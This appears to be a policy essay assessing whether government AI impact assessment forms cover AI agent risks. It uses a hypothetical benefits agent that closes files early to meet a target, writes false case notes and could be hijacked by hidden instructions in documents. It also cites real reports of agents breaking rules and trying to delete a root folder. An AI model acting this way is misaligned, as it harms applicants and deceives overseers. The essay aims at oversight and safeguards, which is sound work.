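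A reader of the form could easily miss that the assistant seems to use a language model. The Government of Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2024), a catalogue entry for what appears to be the same tool, mentions natural-language conversations and has "generative" as a keyword. In the assessment, the department compared the AI to a recipe with ordered steps. It also ticked "content generation", but on that version of the questionnaire this meant sorting and serving content. The Government of Canada's published results show that officials also ticked it for a tool that ranks Employment Insurance claims for recalculation.

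Public Services and Procurement Canada wrote one version of its assessment for tests with synthetic data, which began in April 2024, and another for tests with real pay data, which began in August (Government of Canada, 2024). The switch to real data was a sensible time to reopen the assessment, but the wording hardly changed. In April the department expected no effect on people's freedoms from using "AI and synthetic data". In August it kept the sentence and replaced "synthetic" with "production". The raw score stayed at 54, which is defensible because the April answers had already counted personal information. Both versions also report that the assistant cut the time spent on a case by an average of 22%, so a reader can't tell whether the tests with real data confirmed that figure.

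Neither version discusses goal-directed misbehaviour. That may be reasonable, because the department says the assistant supports staff "without ever taking action itself", which would mean it can't, for example, close a case early. But the August version says the assistant will spare staff from filling in start dates, job classifications and salaries in case notes, and the Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* says the assistant "automates routine tasks". An assistant that drafts case notes can put a false statement in someone's file without needing any other permission.

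The department's assessment does not mention deceptive outputs either. The assistant lists the steps behind each of its recommendations, and the department treats this list as a safeguard because staff can check it. The experiments on reasoning text suggest that such a list can be incomplete or wrong. Staff still have to make their own assessment, which helps if they consult the original records as well as the list.

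In the April version, the department promised to log every change to the model and to record which version supported each decision. It did not say what it would do if a new version behaved differently.

Other answers are weaker:

| Subject of the question | The department's answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs between clients' interests and programme objectives | It will optimise speed, accuracy and quality | Any case where faster work would harm an employee |
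| Effect on health and well-being | Moderate, because pay staff will have less tedious work | Employees whose pay stays wrong |
| Effect on economic interests | Little or none, though wider use could save money | The employees' pay |
| Whether the algorithm is hard to explain | No | How a language model arrives at a recommendation |
| Tests for bias and "unexpected outcomes" | Yes, for the datasets | Unexpected behaviour by the assistant |

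In the first three rows, the answers omit points that the questions left room for. The box on trade-offs is where a benefits office might notice the danger in its ten-day target, but the department used it to promise to do everything well. The gap in the last row comes from the form, whose question covers only datasets.

Better answers might not have changed the result. If the department had called the algorithm both a trade secret and hard to explain, the raw score would have been at most 60 out of 126 (48%), still Level II.

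### Which model, and which applications

New Zealand officials used a form designed for AI to assess GovGPT, a chatbot that looks up facts on public websites before it answers. Their completed *Microsoft Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* describes the model as "OpenAI's current large language model". That description stays true each time the chatbot switches to OpenAI's newest model. This real entry resembles the invented DPIA entry "language model, hosted by provider", even though the form was not derived from a privacy assessment.

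Dutch public bodies offer clearer examples of reuse. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *GovChat-NL/GAIMS* covers a generative AI platform that the municipality of Meierijstad has used since December 2025. Under "impact assessment", the entry lists a DPIA and an information risk analysis. Another entry in the register, for the Province of Limburg's version of the platform, lists only a DPIA.

The platform has a chat assistant and a launcher that opens other AI applications for staff. If the municipality later adds an agent to the launcher, the platform will be able to do more under the same name. The DPIA may cover such a change, but someone who sees only "DPIA" in the register can't tell whether it does.

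### Interviews with people who assess high-risk AI

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, held between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered AI systems used in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

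None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical matters, and legal or business risks, and some also looked for bias. Awareness of discrimination risks had grown since the agency's 2020 study, but this did not necessarily lead to better assessments. One deployer of a recruitment system tested for gender and age bias but introduced no new process or policy afterwards.

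None of the respondents in public benefits mentioned the right to social security and social assistance, which is in the same article of the EU Charter as housing assistance. Someone who has not thought about that right is unlikely to look for unusual ways software could take benefits away.

Respondents relied heavily on human oversight as a safeguard, as the Canadian department did. The agency warns that people may trust a system's output too readily and that oversight can't be the only protection. One asylum official described sending reports to the security authorities and never hearing back, so even someone involved in the process may not find out whether the system was right.

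When the interviews took place, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, and there was no official template for the FRIA. The interviews therefore show what people did before they had the template, not how well it will work. Thirty-eight interviews also can't establish what share of organisations send AI projects through their privacy teams.

### What developers of agents worry about

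People who build agents have seen them fail, so they may think of misbehaviour more readily. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for about an hour each. The developers described risks in their own products, ranked five of them, and mapped the causes, consequences and safeguards for a risk their team had tried to reduce.

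These are the risks that at least seven of them raised:

| Risk | Developers out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate output from the model | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of personal information or intellectual property | 14 |
| Attacks on, or damage to, connected tools and data | 10 |
| The agent breaking its own rules | 8 |
| Results that nobody can reproduce | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for actions | 8 |
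| Errors that build up over several steps | 7 |

Goal-directed misbehaviour appears most clearly in the fifth row. One developer said the agent's rules could be violated, "so the constraints are not really constraints". The security team warned another that an agent was trying to find and delete a root folder, which holds everything else on a computer. Only eight of the 35 raised rule-breaking as a leading concern. Lee and colleagues had recruited people with experience of reducing agents' risks, so other developers may think of it less often. The figures count how many people raised a risk in an interview, not how often agents break rules.

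The developers did not treat deception as a separate concern. They talked about inaccuracy, which covers false statements but not whether the agent had information that contradicted them. Capability jumps were not among their concerns either, and one developer found larger models reassuring, giving made-up tool calls a low rank because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". That may be correct for tool calls, but it is a poor reason to expect more honesty, since larger models were not consistently more honest in the MASK tests.

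Developers who knew about a risk often did not fix it. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering cost of safeguards, and 15 said that some risks belonged to another team or fell outside their job. When asked about reproducibility, one said that beyond a certain point it was "basically the organization's responsibility". An impact assessment can help if it names a person who must deal with the risk.

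Seventeen developers also worried that many safeguards themselves run on language models. An assessor may write that "a second system validates every output" without knowing that this system can make the same kinds of mistake as the first. For the benefits agent, a fixed program that compares case notes with the tool log would be easier to trust than another model reading the notes.

### The case for reusing the privacy process

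Privacy teams have some advantages over a new AI office because they already have staff, a place in the project timetable and legal backing, including fines for skipping a required DPIA. Legal force seems to influence developers. Eleven of the 35 at IBM ranked risks partly by the consequences of breaking the law, and Lee and colleagues name the GDPR and the AI Act as important catalysts. A deployer of recruitment software told the EU agency that "cowboy" firms had done whatever they liked with personal data before the GDPR.

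A provider of an asylum system told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that it needed a template similar to the DPIA, because the DPIA forces people to think about relevant questions. But a respondent in public benefits said they were already "somewhat drowning" in well-meaning guidelines and regulations. More forms could leave assessors less time for each one.

The Dutch government ran into this problem with its Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), published in 2021. After a pilot, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) received recommendations to clarify how the FRAIA relates to other assessments and to coordinate the work when several municipalities use the same algorithm. Sharing assessments would also work well for agents. If twenty towns rent the same benefits agent and one discovers that it closes files early, the other nineteen can use that finding, provided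 that each still checks its own permissions.

Privacy staff also notice things that developers overlook. Lee and colleagues found that broader harms such as loss of privacy and jobs were not central concerns for the developers, although 14 did worry about leaks. The office needs both a data protection officer and a developer to help fill in the form. The officer would ask why the benefits agent can read every file in the office, and the developer would be more likely to know that the agent sometimes ignores instructions.

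The objection to reuse is that people focus on what the form covers. This fits the EU agency's interviews, in which respondents paid most attention to data protection and little to other rights. Completing a privacy form can also make people in an organisation feel that they have finished. The impact assessment field in the Meierijstad entry is filled in, so the register's maintainers have no obvious reason to ask whether the assessment covered an agent's behaviour.

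But the interviews don't show that the inherited DPIA form caused the gap. Without it, some of these organisations might have assessed nothing. No deployer in the study used a structured method for rights, even though the Netherlands was one of the five countries and its dedicated rights form had been available for about three years when the interviews began. GovGPT's assessors had a template made for AI and still described the model in a way that could never go out of date.

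A risk list designed for AI can also have gaps. Lee and colleagues compared the developers' concerns with an existing catalogue, the AI Risk Atlas, and found that it did not fully cover three of them, including agents breaking their own rules. The developers raised that concern because they had seen it or could imagine it in their products. This suggests that an organisation can safely keep its privacy process but should not rely only on questions inherited from privacy or older AI governance.

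### Form, completion, expertise and enforcement

A weak assessment can have several causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. In the Canadian pay case, the assessment was clearly completed carelessly. An official could have answered the existing question on economic interests by mentioning that the assistant affects what people are paid. The swapped word in the August version also suggests that someone updated the document without reconsidering the answer.

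This problem predates AI assessments. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments* reviews research on many kinds of assessment and finds that officials often do the minimum. Studies of regulatory assessments in the EU, Germany, Sweden and the UK found that work tended to start late. Officials using a Dutch template also tended to complete it late, which left little room to consider alternatives. An assessment of an AI agent written in the week before launch would have the same limitation, even if the template asked good questions.

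The finding with the broadest support is that people who write assessments lack expertise. The EU agency found that people struggled to understand risks even when they knew that risks existed, and several asked for training. Nine IBM developers said that agents were too new to have settled practices, resources or clear responsibilities. Kaye (2024) interviewed two Treasury Board officials for *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. They said that AIAs improved when legal and subject experts joined the technical staff. IT departments had often run the earlier assessments. The officials oversee the programme and gave no measurements, but their account fits the interviews elsewhere.

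There is less evidence on enforcement. Canadian departments don't have to work with the Treasury Board team, although one of the officials thinks the assessments are more robust when they do. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies list periodic review, peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges and risks in *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The EU agency argues that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight, and notes that some data protection authorities already lack resources. Weak enforcement is therefore a plausible cause, but none of these sources compares the same form under strict and lax supervision.

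The evidence for a defect in the forms is in their wording, such as the questionnaire's use of "unexpected outcomes" to refer to datasets. It is harder to show that better wording would have improved this department's answer, given what it wrote in the open text boxes. A direct question would probably help a careful assessor who has never seen an agent fail, but a careless one would probably answer it with another promise.

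A fairly cheap trial could separate these causes. Researchers could give two groups of privacy officers a description of the benefits agent. One group would use the current form, and the other would use the same form with an added question about forbidden shortcuts. The researchers would then count how many in each group identify the early closures. Giving half of each group an hour with an engineer would show whether expertise matters more than the question.

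### What a published assessment cannot show

Public examples may not be representative, because they come only from places that publish them. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18% of countries require disclosure of government AI systems. Canada is one of the more open countries, but Kaye counted just 22 published AIAs in 2024, and nearly half came from the immigration department. Findings about those 22 may therefore reflect visa processing more than government use of AI in general.

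Canada has since added a register of AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries from 42 federal institutions and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries describe technical functions and efficiency but mostly leave out staff discretion, training and how people deal with uncertainty. These omissions matter for an agent because the main safeguard may be an officer who knows when to distrust a summary. Sorting the entries into categories required judgement, and the researchers settled disagreements by discussion without calculating how consistently they coded.

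The ratio of 22 to 409 doesn't show that departments skipped most of their AIAs, because the counts come from different years and many internal tools don't support decisions about clients. Internal tools can still cause harm. Government staff use the pay assistant, for example, and they suffer if it is wrong.

Even published scores can mislead readers who compare only the points. The Employment Insurance tool whose assessment ticked "content generation" scored 27 points and was rated Level II, while the Government of Canada's other assessment for Employment Insurance recalculations scored 30 but was rated Level I, the lower level. This is probably because the two assessments used different versions of the questionnaire, with different maximum scores.

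Important details may also be outside the form. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in Canada, told Kaye that he was surprised to find a gender analysis published with one AIA. Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how a system categorises applicants. In New Zealand, officials released the GovGPT assessment under a freedom of information law but marked some parts "out of scope", so a risk missing from the released version might appear in the parts they withheld.

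Published assessments tend not to show the cases where the process worked best, or the risks that assessors knew about and left out. Suppose a benefits official drafting an AIA notices that the agent has permission to close files, and removes that permission before publication. The published form will describe a harmless agent and look as if the assessment found nothing. If the official persuades the office to drop the project, there may be no published form at all.

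Outside pressure makes it even harder to judge what an assessment achieved. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José. While the assessment was under way, a front-page article revealed the pilot to the public. If a city changes its plans after such coverage, readers can't tell from the finished assessment whether the assessors' work or the article led to the change.

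The pay assistant may have changed in this way. In March 2026 the department published an assessment for a Compensation Virtual Assistant about to go into production. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) describes it as a search tool that checks staff questions against approved policies and links to the original documents. The 2024 assistant had analysed individual employees' accounts. If this is the same project, the department seems to have dropped the part that used the most personal data and where mistakes could do the most harm. The catalogue entry gives no reason for the change, which could be due to the AIA, a disappointing test, or the budget.

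## Revised templates and assessments designed for agents

Most general-purpose lists of AI risks don't cover agents well. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares the risk categories used by the authors' auditing company with 18 outside laws, standards and risk lists. Twelve had a close match for privacy, but only five had one for agents, and four of those five date from 2025 or later. The EU AI Act, which contains the FRIA, had only a weak match for agents.

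Eticas sells audits, and its own staff judged the matches. The comparison also left out the GDPR and Canada's AIA. A law can cover an agent's failures under another heading, such as reliability. Still, the result is consistent with the gaps in the three forms. Governments and researchers have since begun to write assessments specifically for agents.

### Asking what an agent can do

The Government of Canada built its 2026 guide on agentic AI around two principles. "Bounded autonomy" means an agent works within explicit limits on its data, tools, permissions and scope. "Recoverability" means people can pause or stop the agent and quickly return to a safe state. Departments should assume an agent, a tool or a password may eventually be compromised, so they need a way to recover even if the limits seem tight.

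To set the limits, a department documents what the agent can read and do, and considers the harm each kind of access could cause. A person should confirm any action that changes a system, such as sending, publishing, spending or updating records, unless the action is trivial to reverse and its impact is demonstrably low. In the benefits office, the agent might add a routine reminder to a case file without approval, but it would always need approval to send a letter, because a letter can't be recalled once sent.

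For recoverability, the department needs an off switch outside the agent and a log that the agent can't change. If staff can't fully undo an action, lawyers should help decide whether an agent is appropriate for it. If the official responsible for an agent leaves, the department should pause it unless someone else takes over. Managers can also run a drill to measure how long it takes to pause the agent and repair its mistakes, even if they don't know how likely those mistakes are.

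The guide's story about the service agent that closed tickets has a second version, in which the department prepared properly. The agent is set up without the ability to change a ticket's status, any attempt to close one pauses the agent and alerts the team, and staff have already tested how to reopen tickets. During a surge in demand, the agent triggers closures anyway, and the team quickly corrects them. Even in the government's own illustration, the limit fails and the alert lets the team respond. This is a good argument for having both, but the story is invented, so it can't show that the safeguards work.

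Security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US also recommend strict access controls and layered defences, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*. Few dispute that an assessor should ask about permissions, but it's harder to decide what to do with the answers.

### A scored example from Singapore

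Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, offer a method for this, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. Two of them work for Singapore's government technology agency. They start from what an agent can do, such as run code or send official letters, because many different products give an agent the same ability. An organisation then goes through five steps:

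1. It lists the agent's parts, its design and its capabilities.
2. It looks up the risks for each in a register, which has 46 in the published draft.
3. It rates the impact and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5.
4. It drops any risk that falls below its chosen threshold for either rating.
5. It applies the register's controls to the rest.

Their first example is "Researcher", a hypothetical agent that searches the web and writes reports. Of the register's risks, 38 apply to it. The company's threshold is 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and 10 risks remain, with 17 controls. These are some of the scores:

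| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions on malicious websites | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Invented or false content | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Errors that spread from one agent to the next | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| A compromised model | 3 | 1 | No |
| A model whose behaviour is poorly aligned with its instructions | 2 | 1 | No |

Dropping misalignment makes sense here, because a person reads every report and the agent has a narrow task. The same threshold would be dangerous in the benefits office. An official might rate the letter to the violent husband 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood, and the office then wouldn't have to do anything about the risk. A more cautious company in the second example lowers its likelihood threshold to 3, which would still exclude the letter. The EDPB's DPIA form handles this better, because its footnote lets a controller refuse to accept a very severe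 risk even if it is unlikely.

The framework prompts an assessor to consider misalignment, vague instructions and excessive permissions, which none of the three older forms lists. But the example has errors. Some of the risk numbers it lists as kept don't exist in the register, and others belong to risks that the detailed scoring rejects. Khoo and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't yet evaluated the framework empirically.

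### Limits that a low score cannot offset

The AEPD adopts a simpler test for agents, the Rule of 2. It began in 2021 as security advice for web browsers, and others, including Meta, later adapted it. An agent may have at most two of these three properties without further safeguards:

- it processes information that the organisation does not control;
- it has access to sensitive information;
- it takes actions automatically.

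The AEPD's example is an agent that answers e-mail. Anyone can write to it, it can search the user's files, and it can send replies, so an attacker could write a message that makes it send those files out. The AEPD says nobody should allow this configuration.

The benefits agent also breaks the rule, because it reads documents from strangers, has access to every case file, and sends letters without human approval. The office can't guarantee that every payslip is free of hidden instructions, and the agent needs personal data to process claims, so the office would have to remove automatic action. A clerk would then approve each letter and status change. If each application involves one letter and one status change, and each approval takes a minute, 1,000 applications a month would take about 33 hours, or most of a working week for one clerk.

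The rule's main strength is that no likelihood rating can override this requirement. However, the rule was designed to guard against attacks, and the early closures can happen without an attacker. An agent that worked only on trusted internal files could satisfy the rule and still close them early to meet a target. A false summary can also mislead an officer even when the agent takes no automatic action. The AEPD calls the rule a minimum for cybersecurity and a starting point for the wider analysis.

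The TrustX framework by Liu and colleagues combines a score with a limit of this kind. The assessor rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, memory, reversibility and data sensitivity. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, whatever its average. For example, a tool that advises on decisions averages 1.42, which would normally count as low, but its use of regulated data puts it in the top tier.

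The benefits agent would get a 3 for its data, its long-term memory and its irreversible letters. The top tier brings controls such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and perhaps board approval. But the version of the agent that only recommends would also get a 3 for its data, so both would be in the same tier. Liu and colleagues scored seven typical kinds of agent and placed four in the top tier and none in the lowest, so an office with ten agents would learn little from the tiers about which to examine first.

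They anticipate the complaint that the rule is too restrictive. They reply that no number of harmless features makes up for one dangerous feature, and that developers who find it early can build safeguards around it. That is a sound reason for a limit, but they also accept that the result depends on the scorer. In their example, an agent that makes purchases and payments gets a 1 for authority to act, the score for a read-only tool. The rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, which would have moved the agent to the top tier.

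None of the twelve dimensions covers the agent's target or whether its reports are true, so the benefits office could complete the form without mentioning the ten-day deadline.

### Evidence from the provider

An office can answer questions about permissions itself, but it needs somebody else's tests to answer questions about the model. Singapore's register lists a structured comparison of several models as a fundamental control against misalignment, but lists reading the developer's system card only as a best practice for high-risk systems. A small office would probably want to reverse those priorities, since it can read a system card in an afternoon but may not be able to test several models.

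The EU's Code of Practice already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. A form could require the office to obtain the relevant results, but the wording of the question matters. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published tests of whether an old model, GPT-4-0314, would reveal e-mail addresses from earlier in a conversation. It revealed none when asked plainly, 51% after the testers showed it one example of such a disclosure, and 84% after three examples.

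A vendor could truthfully report the 0%. The 45% average would also hide how quickly the protection collapsed. Eticas grades a system on its worst result, which here earns an E, the lowest grade. A form should therefore ask for the worst result and the conditions that produced it. The benefits agent's vendor would have to report how often the agent makes false statements both with and without a deadline.

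The office must also decide what result is acceptable. For this kind of leak, Eticas starts its most serious band at 60%, although it adds that in regulated settings a single leak may justify a higher rating. A benefits office would want a far stricter limit. If it will tolerate one false report in 1,000 cases, it would need about 3,000 test cases without a false report to be 95% confident that the true rate is below that. A vendor with many customers can run that many, but an office that has to write its own test files probably can't.

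### Reviewing changes from an agent's records

Test results cover only one version of an agent, so some governments also want monitoring to continue after launch. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises public bodies to monitor an agent's behaviour, tool use, memory and permissions, and to be able to roll the system back, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*. The agency also recommends centralised oversight of agents through "control towers". Monitoring can provide the review trigger that a form lacks, but only if the office decides in advance which signal will reopen the assessment.

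Ordinary logs may not be enough to judge a proposed change. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested rules that block a risky action and let the agent try again. They couldn't decide whether to adopt either of two such rules from a log of 7,200 earlier runs, because it didn't record what the agent does after a refusal. The researchers then restored saved copies of the system from the moment of each blocked action and let the agent continue from there. This led to the same decisions as live testing.

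The benefits office would face this problem if it took away the agent's power to close files. Its old logs would show thousands of closures but not what the agent does when it can't close a file. To find out, the office would need saved test cases in which the agent runs under the new restriction. It should plan for them before launch, because it can't record them later.

### Safety cases

An assessment form covers the same subjects for every system. AIGS Canada wants to make safety cases compulsory for automated decisions. A safety case starts instead from the claim that one particular use of a system is safe enough, which someone could prove wrong.

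The benefits office might claim that its agent is safe enough to prepare applications for six months if a clerk approves every letter and status change. It would have to support at least four narrower claims:

- The agent can't send a letter or change a status alone. Staff try both in a test account, and the software blocks them.
- Clerks notice bad letters and closures. A supervisor slips 50 wrong ones into the approval queue, and the clerks catch nearly all of them.
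- The officer doesn't rely on false notes. A separate program compares each note with the tool log.
- The office will know when the model changes. The contract requires notice, and staff rerun old cases before the switch.

A safety case requires the office to test whether the clerks' approval works. On the three existing forms, it can write "a clerk approves every letter" without testing that. If the clerks catch only 30 of the 50, the argument fails, and the office must give them more time, send fewer letters or drop the agent.

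But an author who wants to launch the agent can choose a claim that is easy to defend and leave out unfavorable evidence, so someone independent has to look for flaws in the argument. There is also little evidence of how well safety cases would work for agents in public offices. Their use in nuclear power and aviation is encouraging, but engineers in those fields usually know more about how their systems fail. Because of the work involved, an office might reserve safety cases for agents that violate the Rule of 2.

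### Trials of new templates

Privy, a tool for assessing privacy risks in AI products, has had one of the more careful trials. In *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 24 people who build AI products, none of them privacy experts, to one of two versions of the tool. Twelve used a structured worksheet, and the other twelve followed the same steps with a language model that suggested risks and asked questions about their plans. Each participant chose three privacy risks for an invented product and proposed safeguards. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the results without knowing which version had produced them, on a scale where 3 means they slightly disagreed that the work was good and 4 means they slightly agreed.

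| What the experts rated, from 1 to 6 | Worksheet | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The risks are relevant | 4.06 | 5.09 |
| The risks are severe | 4.49 | 5.46 |
| The plan addresses the risks | 3.35 | 4.37 |
| The plan is practical | 3.42 | 4.42 |

The suggestions helped. One participant said some risks would not have come up unprompted, but "I know when I see them". An assessor who has never watched an agent fail is in a similar position, so concrete examples of failures may be more useful on a form than another empty box.

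The trial can't show whether a new form helps people find more agent risks. The products were a meeting assistant and a tool for choosing who sees a social media post. Participants picked from a list of twelve privacy risks, and no group used an older form for comparison.

Other studies come close. In *RiskLens* (2026), 21 participants drew how they would assess an AI product's risks, used a tool based on past incidents, and then revised their drawings. This showed how their approach changed, but there was no comparison group using an official form. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), 26 workers sorted agent risks into categories, but the researchers had already described the risks for them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that Bogucka and colleagues designed and evaluated an impact assessment template with practitioners and compliance experts, but that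 template was for AI in general.

No published trial seems to have tested whether people find more agent risks with a revised form than with an existing one. The case for new questions therefore rests on the gaps in current forms and on incidents that people would probably have caught by answering a question about permissions.

### Eight questions for the benefits agent

The questions below could go on any of the three forms. The numbers in them are examples, and each office would have to set its own.

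| Question | Risk | Who holds the answer | Evidence that counts | Result that stops deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the agent told to achieve, and how could it meet that target without helping the applicant? | Goal-directed misbehaviour | Programme manager and experienced clerks | The exact instruction, a list of shortcuts, and tests with applications that nobody could finish in ten days | The agent takes a forbidden shortcut |
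| 2. What can it do without approval, and what can nobody undo? | Goal-directed misbehaviour, including disclosed addresses | IT administrator | A list of permissions from the live system, and an attempt at each blocked action | It can send a letter or close a file alone |
| 3. How often does it report a step that it did not take? | Deceptive output | Vendor before launch, the office afterwards | Case notes compared with a log that the agent can't alter | There is no such log, or tests can't rule out more than one false report in 1,000 cases |
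| 4. Which version of the model did the developer test for misbehaviour and deception, and what was the worst result? | Goal-directed misbehaviour and deceptive output | Model developer, through the vendor | Results with the version, the task and the conditions | The vendor can't name the version or supply results |
| 5. Which cases does the office assume that the agent can't handle? | Capability jump | Clerks | A monthly count of cases passed to a clerk, about 200 at the start | There is no starting count, or it later falls below 150 and nobody has reviewed why |
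| 6. How much notice will the office get of a new model or setting? | Capability jump | Vendor | A contract term, and a rerun of 200 old applications before each change | The vendor can make the change without notice |
| 7. What does the agent carry over from one case to the next? | Emergent risk | IT staff and vendor | A copy of the shared notebook, and the same applications run with and without it | A note about a group changes how the agent treats an individual |
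| 8. How quickly can staff stop the agent, find everyone affected and repair the harm? | Any of these | Service manager | A timed drill | Staff can't stop it from outside, or can't trace the people affected |

The benefits agent would fail question 2 because it has a clerk's access rights. The office could fix that in a day. Question 1 takes more thought, and perhaps nobody will think of the shortcut that the next model finds. Questions 2 and 8 still limit the damage, because they don't depend on predicting how the agent will misbehave.

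An unknown answer should be acceptable while the office is still designing the system, as long as it is visible, but by launch it should count as a reason to stop. This reverses Canada's rule on unknown answers, but only from launch, so early projects wouldn't all look dangerous.

The DPIA and FRIA templates are both still drafts, so there is time to add such questions. The ICO also plans to clarify what it expects of agentic AI while it develops a code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

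### Length, false assurance, duplication and cost

Eight questions that require tests could add weeks to an assessment, but most systems shouldn't need all eight. An office could first ask whether the system can contact anyone or change a record without approval. A tool that only flags missing payslips for a clerk could skip most of the table. Staff would have an incentive to answer "no" to shorten the assessment, so the IT administrator should attach a list of the system's permissions.

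Better forms might also make people too confident. In the *Privy* trial by Lee and colleagues, participants thought their safeguards would be effective against 78% of the risks they had identified. Experts were much less convinced, rating the plans 3.86 on average for addressing those risks, just short of "slightly agree". An office can reduce this danger by deciding before testing which result would stop deployment, and by having someone outside the project team check the tests. Some danger would remain, because the agent may recognise that it is being tested.

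Another complaint is that deployers would repeat work that belongs to providers or to colleagues. In interviews for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), one privacy professional worried that assessing fundamental rights meant "invading some other team's scope". Half of the 16 participants who discussed their views on FRIAs described combining them with DPIAs. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) proposes software that would copy DPIA answers into FRIAs. This would save typing, but staff would still have to check the copied answers.

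For the benefits agent, the overlap with providers is small. Question 4 asks for a copy of the developer's results, and the vendor should be able to run most of the tests for question 3. The other questions depend mainly on the office's target, permissions, staff and contract.

The cost objection is harder to answer. A large ministry can pay for tests and an independent reviewer, while a small town may have one data protection officer who also does other jobs. Towns that rent the same agent could share the cost of testing it. A town that can't get the evidence could still use the agent to draft letters and have a clerk send them, though this would take some staff time. If it can't spare the clerk, it should use a tool that only reads applications and flags missing documents.
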